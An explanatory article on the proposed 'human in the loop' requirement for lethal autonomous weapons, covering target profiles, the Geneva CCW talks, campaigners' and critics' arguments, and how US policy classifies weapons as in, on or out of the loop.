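# The "human in the loop" requirement for lethal autonomous weapons

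## How an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks a target

A lethal autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and critics call them killer robots. The proposed "human in the loop" requirement would allow a weapon to attack a target only after a person has commanded that attack. Scientists, physicians, humanitarian organisations and many governments want some human decision before a weapon kills, but they disagree about how specific that decision must be and how late in the process it must come.

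Weapons that find their own targets long predate the debate over them. The United States first used the Mark 24 Fido, a torpedo that used microphones to home in on submarines, against German U-boats in 1943 (Fleming, 2025, *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

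Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Except for mines, an operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they attack, while also bringing artificial intelligence into targeting.

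### The steps of an attack

When a warship comes under missile fire, its radar *searches* the sky and *detects* an object when an echo stands out from the background. The crew or a computer *identifies* the object as a missile from its speed and direction. If several missiles are coming, the crew or a computer *selects* the one to deal with first. The remaining steps are the *decision* to shoot, the *firing*, and an *assessment* of whether the missile is still flying.

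Machines have long done much of the searching and detecting, and some weapons can run nearly the whole sequence. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the algorithm, and the gun targets and hits them by itself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), people may still be able to interrupt such a defence, but they monitor and react far more slowly than the machine does. The entry puts Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, in the same class.

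Assessment can be the hardest step to automate. A munition that blows itself up along with its target destroys its own sensors, so finding out what it hit requires another sensor or a person.

The dispute is about two of the steps, selecting a target and attacking it. ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021), the report of a March 2016 gathering, calls these the "critical functions" of a weapon. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a drone that only flies itself to the battlefield and a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked. The ICRC also leaves aside software that only helps a person to decide.

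Sources draw the line between selecting and engaging a target in different places. *Warfare* describes Iron Dome's selection as seeing and identifying an object by radar, and treats the judgement that the object is a viable target as part of engagement. The ICRC uses "engage" to mean applying force to a target. Checking whether a target is viable is therefore part of engagement in *Warfare*'s usage but part of selection in the ICRC's. A rule that a human must "select the target" has to specify which act it means.

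When a person controls a weapon directly, they consider the target and decide whether to attack it. With an autonomous weapon, people specify beforehand what it should attack. The weapon compares its sensor data with that specification and fires when they match, without a separate decision about the target.

### Target profiles

A weapon's target profile is the description of a target that it compares with its sensor data. Richard Moyes sets out the idea in *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Moyes distinguishes two ways of applying force. A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell aims at a "where and when". A person has judged that the target is at that place at that time, so the shell doesn't need to detect it. The other kind of weapon aims at a "what". It carries sensors, a machine analyses their data,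 and the weapon applies force wherever and whenever the data fit the profile.

A target profile is a set of conditions, at least some of which the sensor readings must meet before the weapon attacks. It can be very crude. In a typical anti-personnel mine, the only condition is a weight of more than about 10 kilograms, enough to compress a spring. The mine is designed for soldiers, but a child or a sheep also meets the condition. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things weigh that much, but a tractor will still set it off. Other weapons detect the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

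The objects that fit a weapon's target profile never exactly match the objects the user wants to hit, and Moyes treats this gap as one of the main things a user has to manage. A weapon with a very strict profile will pass over real targets whose signals differ slightly from it. A looser profile catches more real targets but also more of everything else, so safety then depends on where the commander uses the weapon. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that looks for hot vehicle engines. It may do what the commander wants on a road with only enemy armour, but it can cause great harm on a road that civilian cars also use. A commander who does not know that cars fit the profile cannot weigh that harm beforehand.

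Machine learning changes how engineers write the target profile. Horowitz describes a loitering munition, a weapon that flies to an area and searches there for something to attack, with an image classifier trained on pictures of, for example, Russian tanks. The classifier checks one image after another, and the munition moves on until it finds a tank. This is still a target profile, and possibly a far more selective one than a spring or a heat sensor. But the conditions are now stored as numbers in a trained model. A user cannot simply read them, so has to rely on tests to learn what else the model will classify as a tank.

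Even a perfect target profile does not describe the target's surroundings. Horowitz's older example is a missile that attacks radars. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, and nobody can control it after that. After flying some distance, it turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz notes that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. A narrower profile would not help, because the missile has found what it was built to find. Someone has to know about the school before the launch or look again before the strike.

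Horowitz does not offer this as a reason to give up such weapons. They are more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War, and Horowitz thinks they generally make civilian deaths less likely. That is a fair argument against treating autonomy as a new evil in itself. It is less relevant to the human-in-the-loop requirement, which poses a choice between a weapon that attacks when it detects a match and an equally accurate one that first needs a person's approval.

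The ICRC concludes that people who activate an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. They know the target profile and any limits they have set on area and time, but the rest depends on what comes within range of the sensors.

### The law and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to all others. Three of its duties matter most here:

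- Distinction: direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive beside the military gain.
- Precautions: take feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomy in weapons. Governments discuss whether to write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which limits particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a decision.

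The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states negotiate, does the drafting. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to write the substance of a possible agreement and leave open whether it would be legally binding. The work has gone slowly. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2026, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026).

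On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report, which included an agreed description of the weapons at issue as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and with loss of life as the result. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at Exeter, examines this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A year earlier the draft used only "select and engage", and whether to add "identify" was among the most debated questions of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding the verb can narrow the description, because if a weapon has to perform all three functions to count, a government can argue that its own weapon falls outside because people do the identifying.

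The word "capable" broadens the description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that a system may fall outside the description if planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but stays inside it if they have only named a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack. Sari thinks the capability test may be too broad, since in a network of sensors and weapons it could cover equipment that merely might feed data into an attack.

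Despite agreement on a description, the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the United States, Russia and others opposed (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The GGE will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument, and the parties will decide its legal form afterwards. Meanwhile, countries are already developing and using weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention (AFP, in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

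### One munition in three versions

Suppose an army wants to send aircraft across a front line and must first destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars. The commander sends a loitering munition with a radio receiver, a camera and a warhead to search an area of 100 square kilometres for two hours. Its target profile describes what air-defence radars look like to the camera and the pattern of their radio emissions.

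Diplomats have similar limits in mind. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the September report has since replaced, lists the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the things a user should restrict. But "air-defence radars" is a category, and nobody has specified which radar the munition should attack. When the munition takes off, the commander does not know whether it will find a radar or what will be next to that radar.

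The munition comes in three versions with the same airframe, sensors, warhead and profile. They differ only in what happens after a match.

The approval version sends an image of the target to an operator and attacks only if the operator commands it to. If no command comes, the search ends after two hours.

The veto version attacks 15 seconds after the match unless the operator stops it, so the attack goes ahead even if the operator is looking at another screen or cannot decide.

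The unsupervised version attacks on the match. Nobody sees the target first.

Suppose that fifty minutes into the search, the munition finds a real enemy radar parked beside a building with two ambulances outside. The radar fits the target profile, which includes nothing about ambulances. In the approval version, an operator has the chance to notice the ambulances, ask what the building is and refuse the attack. In the veto version, the operator has 15 seconds to do this. In the unsupervised version, the only protection is what the commander knew about the area before the launch, at least fifty minutes earlier.

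If the radar instead stands in an open field with no building nearby, and the enemy is jamming the radio link, the approval version can find a lawful target but cannot attack it, and the aircraft that follow will fly into working air defences. Horowitz says Russian jamming has cut the link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones so often that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish the last kilometre to a target on their own. Even with a good link, a radar crew may switch off the radar and drive away while the operator is still studying the image.

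In all three versions, a person chose the area, the hours and the target profile, then launched the munition. Those who would allow the unsupervised version can argue that these choices are the human decision, and that the commander answers for them as for any other use of force. Those who insist on approval reply that the commander decided to attack radars in general, not this particular one beside these ambulances. The two sides disagree about which of the three versions should be lawful and which should be built.

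## What Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons and other researchers ask for

Emilia Javorsky, a Boston-area physician and scientist, founded the non-profit Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons to educate people about autonomous weapons and campaign for a ban on them. The group was very new in April 2019, when she described its work in *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from the CCW talks in Geneva. Its known public statements date from that spring.

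The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has been close to the group from the start. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-wrote the group's editorial, and the institute hosts the group's open letter. Javorsky now directs the institute's Futures Program. Her biography on the institute's website, *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH*, doesn't mention the group, but an undated biography from Long Now Boston, *Emilia Javorsky*, describes her as an advocate at both organisations. It is unclear whether the group still exists.

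### What the group's texts demand

In *Lethal autonomous weapons*, a BMJ editorial of March 2019, Javorsky, Tegmark and Helfand urge health professionals to join the campaign. Ira Helfand was then co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They report growing calls for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for "meaningful human control of all weapons systems". Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean enough human understanding, judgement and power to intervene, but they don't specify when in an attack the person must act.

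Two weeks earlier the group had launched a letter for health professionals, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019), which has since gathered 276 signatures. The signatories call for a ban and contrast the weapons they oppose with semi-autonomous ones, in which human oversight ensures that "each target is validated as ethically and legally legitimate". This is the closest the group comes to demanding a human in the loop. The approval version of the radar-hunting munition fits the letter's description of a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator looks at each radar before the attack, whereas the veto version may strike a radar that nobody has checked.

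Neither the editorial nor the letter contains the words "in the loop". In the podcast, Javorsky objects to a "reckless conversation" about taking "human decision making out of the loop" when the decision is to kill. That objection rules out the unsupervised version, but not clearly the veto version, which specialists usually call "on the loop" because a person watches and can stop it.

The group gives weapons engineers a prohibition but little other guidance. The signatories of the health letter want nobody to use scientific breakthroughs "to automate harm", but they do not say what kind of weapon an engineer may build instead, including what it should show an operator or how long it should wait for a response.

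### One definition, two bans

Javorsky and colleagues take their definition of lethal autonomous weapons from a 2012 article by the philosopher Peter Asaro. It covers any system that can select a target and start a potentially deadly attack "without direct human supervision and direct human involvement in lethal decision making". This wording is ambiguous because it could cover only systems that lack both supervision and involvement, or also systems that lack just one of them.

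| Version of the munition | Does a person supervise? | Does a person take part in the decision? | If the ban applies when both are missing | If the ban applies when either is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Legal | Legal |
| Veto | Yes | Only by stopping the attack | Legal | Illegal |
| Unsupervised | No | No | Illegal | Illegal |

A manufacturer of the veto version would choose the first reading and could cite the editorial, where Javorsky and colleagues write that these weapons would remove "all human control" and represent "the complete automation of lethal harm". The manufacturer could argue that a munition with an operator at the stop button is not completely automatic. A campaigner could reply that, on the same page, Javorsky and colleagues describe acceptable weapons, such as remotely piloted drones, as requiring human oversight, control *and* decision making,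 and the veto version requires no decision from anyone. The manufacturer might then say that an operator who watches for 15 seconds and chooses not to intervene has made a decision. That is plausible when the operator is looking at the radar and much less so when they are looking at another screen, but the munition behaves the same way in both cases.

The definition also depends on what a system is "capable of". If one software setting determines whether a munition waits for human approval or attacks unsupervised, the munition is capable of both. Under a strict reading, the ban could cover it even if the army always waits for approval.

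Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that requiring meaningful human control is "effectively equivalent to a ban" on weapons that lack it. That holds if the ban and the requirement use the same test, but with Asaro's definition they may not. A state could accept the ban on the first reading and keep weapons that give a human a veto, while critics could still argue that 15 seconds is too little time for meaningful control.

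### The AI researchers' letters

AI researchers had been asking for something similar since 2015. That July, they announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a large AI conference, and more than 34,000 people have signed it. The letter calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles because, it says, humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

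The word "offensive" narrows the request considerably and allows for defensive guns like the Phalanx. A munition that crosses a front line to look for radars is offensive in the ordinary sense, but the commander might say it protects the aircraft that follow. The signatories did not say how to settle such a case.

Three years later, the demand shifted from government prohibitions to commitments by researchers themselves. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it, including Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories agree that nobody should delegate the decision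 to take a human life to a machine. The trade site Verdict described the weapons as having no human "in-the-loop" to make the final decision, but the pledge itself does not use that phrase.

A signatory could probably build the approval version in good conscience, since the operator makes the decision. But the unsupervised version uses most of the same engineering, including the camera, classifier and flight software, and a researcher who writes the classifier may not know which version an army will buy. The pledge's phrase "nor support" may or may not cover that work, so each signatory has to decide. The terms on which AI companies now supply armed forces depend more on contracts than on pledges.

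The researchers got a concrete promise from one institution, KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media had linked the centre to armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. In Walsh and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), more than fifty researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until the president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

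The president gave the assurance almost at once, in the researchers' own words. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who organised the boycott, then called it off, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports. A university that depends on collaboration is easier to press in this way than a defence ministry. The assurance was also easy to give, because neither side defined meaningful human control and unmanned navigation is one of the things an autonomous munition needs.

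The Future of Life Institute hosts the 2015 letter, the pledge and the health letter on its website, and many of the same people support them. They show that many researchers share a view, but they are not three independent assessments of the weapons.

### The argument from medicine

The group's most distinctive argument is a comparison with medicine. In June 2018 the American Medical Association adopted its first policy on AI, which used the term "augmented intelligence" to mean that AI should assist a physician's judgement and never replace it. Javorsky and colleagues argue that human decision makers take account of ambiguity, anomalies, weak data and context. They ask how anyone can justify replacing the person who decides whether to kill if the medical profession holds that no algorithm can replace a person in treating patients.

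Read literally, the analogy supports only the approval version. A doctor who uses AI as the association describes looks at the machine's suggestion and then decides. A machine that began treatment unless a doctor objected within 15 seconds would not be augmented intelligence in the association's sense.

Medicine is less consistent than the argument suggests. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the patient automatically, because no doctor could respond in time. A doctor chose the patient and approved the settings beforehand. Defenders of the unsupervised munition can say almost the same about the commander. But the doctor has examined the one person the defibrillator can shock, while the commander has never seen the radar or the ambulances beside it. The better medical rule may be that a machine can act alone on a case that a person has already examined.

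The argument also depends on a premise that could change, because the association's policy rests partly on the belief that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone. If AI alone turned out to do better, someone who cares only about results would remove the doctor, and the analogy would then count against human approval. Javorsky has a second reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with medicine. She finds it morally disturbing in itself to let machines decide who lives and who dies.

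### Cheap weapons and chosen victims

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has campaigned for a ban since 2013, thinks both sides have argued too much about accuracy. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he argues that a ban is in countries' own interest. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because nobody has to supervise each one, someone could send them all at once, which would make them cheap weapons of mass destruction. Russell points out that biologists and chemists made a similar case to the US government about germ weapons in the 1960s, and that President Nixon renounced those weapons in 1969.

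This argument for a ban is the one most closely tied to the human in the loop, because requiring a person to approve each target limits the scale of an attack. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a rate of up to 80 approvals an hour for people who work with Project Maven, a US targeting system. At that rate, a million approvals would take 12,500 hours. A large army with a thousand operators could still finish in about half a day, but a dozen terrorists would need about six weeks without sleep. Even hasty approval, which may be a very weak check on each target, therefore forces anyone planning a massacre to recruit many accomplices.

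That limit lasts only as long as the approval step stays in the weapon. Marta Bo, an international lawyer, notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that targeting systems that wait for a person's approval can be switched to work without it. A criminal who buys such a drone has no reason to leave the step in place. If proliferation is the main worry, a rule about how armies use weapons is a weak remedy, and a ban on making small anti-personnel weapons would be better.

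Tegmark convened a meeting of advocates and opponents in Boston in late 2019, where they considered setting a minimum size and payload for autonomous weapons. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The limit would outlaw swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell considers this better than nothing but worries that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. The radar-hunting munition would probably be large enough to be allowed in all three versions.

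Javorsky's strongest reason is her fear of weapons that select people by face, neighbourhood or community. Russell imagines a swarm ordered to kill every male aged between 12 and 60 in a city. Neither conventional bombs nor earlier weapons of mass destruction can target people this selectively.

Someone who wants to destroy an ethnic group will approve every strike, so the protection from a human in the loop comes from the other people such a person needs, some of whom may refuse. The podcast's host makes this point when she mentions acts that even loyal soldiers might not carry out. But refusal is far from certain. In the same episode, Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom says that drone strikes already often target men of military age as a category, and people pilot those drones. The radar-hunting munition raises the concern only slightly, because its target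 profile describes equipment and the soldiers who operate the radar are killed because of where they are.

### The deadline of 2019

Javorsky described prevention as a habit from medicine, where avoiding a disease is easier than treating it. In April 2019, she thought the world had "maybe a few months to a year" and had to agree by December that nobody should ever build these weapons. She warned that the opportunity might be gone after that, because contracts, lobbies and military interests would form around the weapons.

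Many armed forces already had autonomous weapons of some kind, so in one sense the opportunity had passed long before. Javorsky meant the newer kind, which are cheap, use AI and hunt people. Even for these, little time was left. Russell recalls that in November 2017 the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but a Turkish manufacturer had shown the Kargu drone earlier that year. Its current version is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive.

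States reached no agreement in 2019. A 2021 UN report described Kargu drones in Libya in 2020, where retreating fighters were, in the words Russell quotes, "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell takes this as an autonomous attack, though "remotely" leaves some doubt about whether the drones or their operators chose the targets. The Geneva talks failed again in 2021, when the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023. The Harvard Gazette's *Human rights specialist lays out legal, ethical problems of military weapons systems* connects the resolution with growing international calls for limits or bans. States still have no treaty at the end of 2026.

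Prevention in Javorsky's sense has failed. Her claim that nobody can undo these weapons once they exist is less certain. Campaigners obtained the treaty against anti-personnel mines after armies had used mines for decades, and germ weapons existed before governments banned them. But mines and germ weapons had lost much of their military appeal by the time they were banned. Drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link have become more useful, which makes a complete ban harder to win now than in 2019. Armies would give up less under a requirement for human approval, which might still be achievable.

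### Who answers for a mistake

Javorsky and colleagues also warn that autonomous weapons could kill civilians in error "with no clarity around responsibility and justifiability". A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge. If the munition misidentifies an ambulance as a radar vehicle and hits it, and nobody intended or foresaw this, there may be no one to prosecute.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, replies that this gap already exists. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is a tank, commits no crime either. In his view, autonomous weapons are a new problem only if they widen the gap. Bo accepts that the gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. When an air strike kills civilians, the analyst can blame pressure from the commander and the commander can blame the intelligence, so "mistake" comes to mean faults that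 nobody has to take responsibility for. AI adds more people to that chain, such as programmers and the people who label training images.

Human approval gives an investigator someone to question, but that person may not be the one at fault. Bo cites aviation as a warning, because automated systems took over more and more of the flying while the pilot remained responsible. An operator might approve the strike on the radar from an image that cuts off the ambulances, after the commander has ordered a decision within ten seconds. Punishing the operator would satisfy a demand for accountability without fixing what caused the deaths. The argument from responsibility supports human approval only if the operator has real control over the outcome and the commander and designers remain answerable for their own choices.

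### Could machines obey the law better than people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified the target, and it does not shoot out of panic or revenge. If Arkin is right, requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

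Heller (2023) extends the point to challenge the critics, whose arguments, he says, assume a soldier who sees the world accurately, understands it rationally, feels no destructive emotions and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, because real soldiers are biased, frightened and exhausted, especially in combat. Heller expects machines eventually to comply with IHL better than soldiers "ever have or ever will".

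In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks weapons may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in a city. He concludes that people should be kept in the loop only where the weapon cannot be trusted.

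Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, trace one of Heller's figures for machine recognition, an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent, to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. This is a fair objection to a claim about battlefields, but it weakens as the technology improves, and Heller can reply that nobody expects soldiers to improve at the same pace. Bo's doubt may last longer. Armies publish little about how often their own people misidentify targets, so there is often no human error rate to compare with the machine's. Heller answers that laboratory studies and figures on soldiers' shooting fill part of this gap. They do, but they don't cover the task in question here, judging a picture that a munition has sent.

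*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* says the useful question is how well people perform with autonomous weapons compared with people using ordinary ones. The choice between a version that needs an operator's approval for each attack and an unsupervised version is narrower, because the machine is identical in both and the operator can only approve or reject what it has found. If commanders use the two versions in the same places with the same target profile, the approval version can attack only objects that the unsupervised one would also attack. An operator who approves everything doesn't change the weapon's accuracy, apart from the effect of any changes on the ground during the delay.

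That considerably weakens Heller's critique in this case, because fear, noise and heat distort the judgement of a soldier under fire far more than that of an operator in a distant command post. The operator still tends to trust the machine too much or too little, and Heller is right that too little trust does harm. An operator who wrongly refuses a strike leaves a working radar to threaten the aircraft that follow, and a commander who loses aircraft may turn to heavier and less accurate weapons. The approval step can also do harm indirectly, if commanders send the munition into a crowded town because they count on the operator to catch its errors. These harms could outweigh the benefit in some operations. But they come from missed targets and careless planning, and evidence that soldiers are irrational does not show how large they are.

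Heller argues that IHL works mostly through visible, binary distinctions, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, so a machine that recognises objects well could apply much of it. This is persuasive for the principle of distinction, and an air-defence radar is an easy example. But the radar remains a military target with the ambulances beside it, so the issue is whether the likely harm to the people in and around the building would be excessive. Heller mentions proportionality here only as a proviso. Recognising the ambulances is a task for a classifier, but better recognition would not enable it to weigh them against the threat to the aircraft.

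Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, are willing to grant nearly all of Heller's argument. They would object to autonomous weapons even if the machines followed the law more faithfully than any soldier, because the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but almost never requires them. People can choose not to kill when the law would let them, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force to the full extent that its instructions and the law allow, leaving no room for restraint.

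In the open field, with no civilians nearby, an operator might see the radar's crew abandoning it and decide that they no longer need to be killed, whereas the munition would detect a radar that fits its profile. Heller has answered this kind of argument before. He thinks that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill has unintended consequences that make war less humane on balance, and that the human mind that brings compassion also brings anger and prejudice. A better classifier cannot settle this dispute, which affects how someone would write the rule. If human approval exists to catch the machine's errors, a government could drop it once the errors became rare enough. But if it exists to preserve the freedom not to kill, greater accuracy would not make it unnecessary, and the operator must be free to refuse a strike that is lawful, accurate and ordered.

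## Deciding whether a weapon is in, on or out of the loop

Anyone who applies a human-in-the-loop rule must first decide which weapons meet it. The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three kinds:

- In the loop: the robot can pick targets and use force "only with a human command".
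- On the loop: the robot does both by itself, but a human operator oversees it and can override it.
- Out of the loop: the robot does both "without any human input or interaction".

The approval version of the radar-hunting munition is therefore in the loop, the veto version is on the loop and the unsupervised version is out of the loop. The ban Human Rights Watch proposed covers out-of-the-loop weapons and also on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that they are effectively out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported autonomous weapons, wanted them to have a human override but likewise thought oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

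### Where the phrase comes from

The loop is an idea from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each action comes back to the controller as a new measurement. In some systems a person performs one of the steps, as when a pilot reads the altimeter and pulls back the stick.

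*The End of the Loop* (2026), by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, traces the phrase "human in the loop" to M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops that run without a person and systems "containing a human in the loop", in which the person was a working part. "On the loop" came later and describes someone who watches a system that would run just as well without them.

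Many military writers now take "the loop" to mean the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, used to describe combat. A decision in combat lacks the obvious boundary of a thermostat's loop. The decision to destroy a radar might begin when the radar appears on a screen, or a week earlier with an order to clear a route for aircraft.

US officials have used the phrase loosely to describe policy. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the armed forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to keep up with events. A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's head of AI, doubted that a human could be in the loop for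 every autonomous decision. They were talking about different systems, so their remarks do not describe a single policy.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The formal US policy avoids the phrase. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, the same month as the Human Rights Watch report. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target:

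- A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The Pentagon therefore counts an on-the-loop weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous" instead. A manufacturer who advertised the veto version as semi-autonomous would be using the term correctly by the encyclopedia's definition but not by the directive's. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

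The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which level is appropriate or require anyone to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the weapon, so even the unsupervised munition could comply.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more operator input. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not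 at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The approval version of the munition would not need the review. The veto and unsupervised versions would, because hunting radars beyond a front line is not local defence. The approval version would also need review if a single software setting could switch it to the unsupervised one, because the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

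The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by how the armed forces intend to use them. A munition that can attack on its own, but that nobody plans to use that way, arguably fits both definitions. The chair of the Geneva talks avoided this overlap by making capability the test.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already included the "appropriate levels" standard. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but, according to Breaking Defense, imposed no major new limits.

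On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it still applies.

The memorandum gives some idea of the revision's direction. It demands faster adoption of AI and requires all AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That describes a person on the loop. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. A Senate panel has since approved more detailed rules for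 autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command goes ahead, officers may have to make these classifications much more often.

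### Six questions for classifying a weapon

The definitions are easier to apply as a series of questions, asked in this order:

1. Which decision is at issue?
2. Who starts the attack?
3. Once the particular target is known, what happens if the human does nothing?
4. How long does the human have?
5. What can the human see?
6. Can anyone still stop the attack?

For a rule about killing, the decision that matters is whether to attack a particular target. If broader decisions counted, every weapon would satisfy the rule. The former judge James Baker, whom DiNapoli quotes, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. That is true, but in that sense a human is also in the loop when a landmine or a rifle is used.

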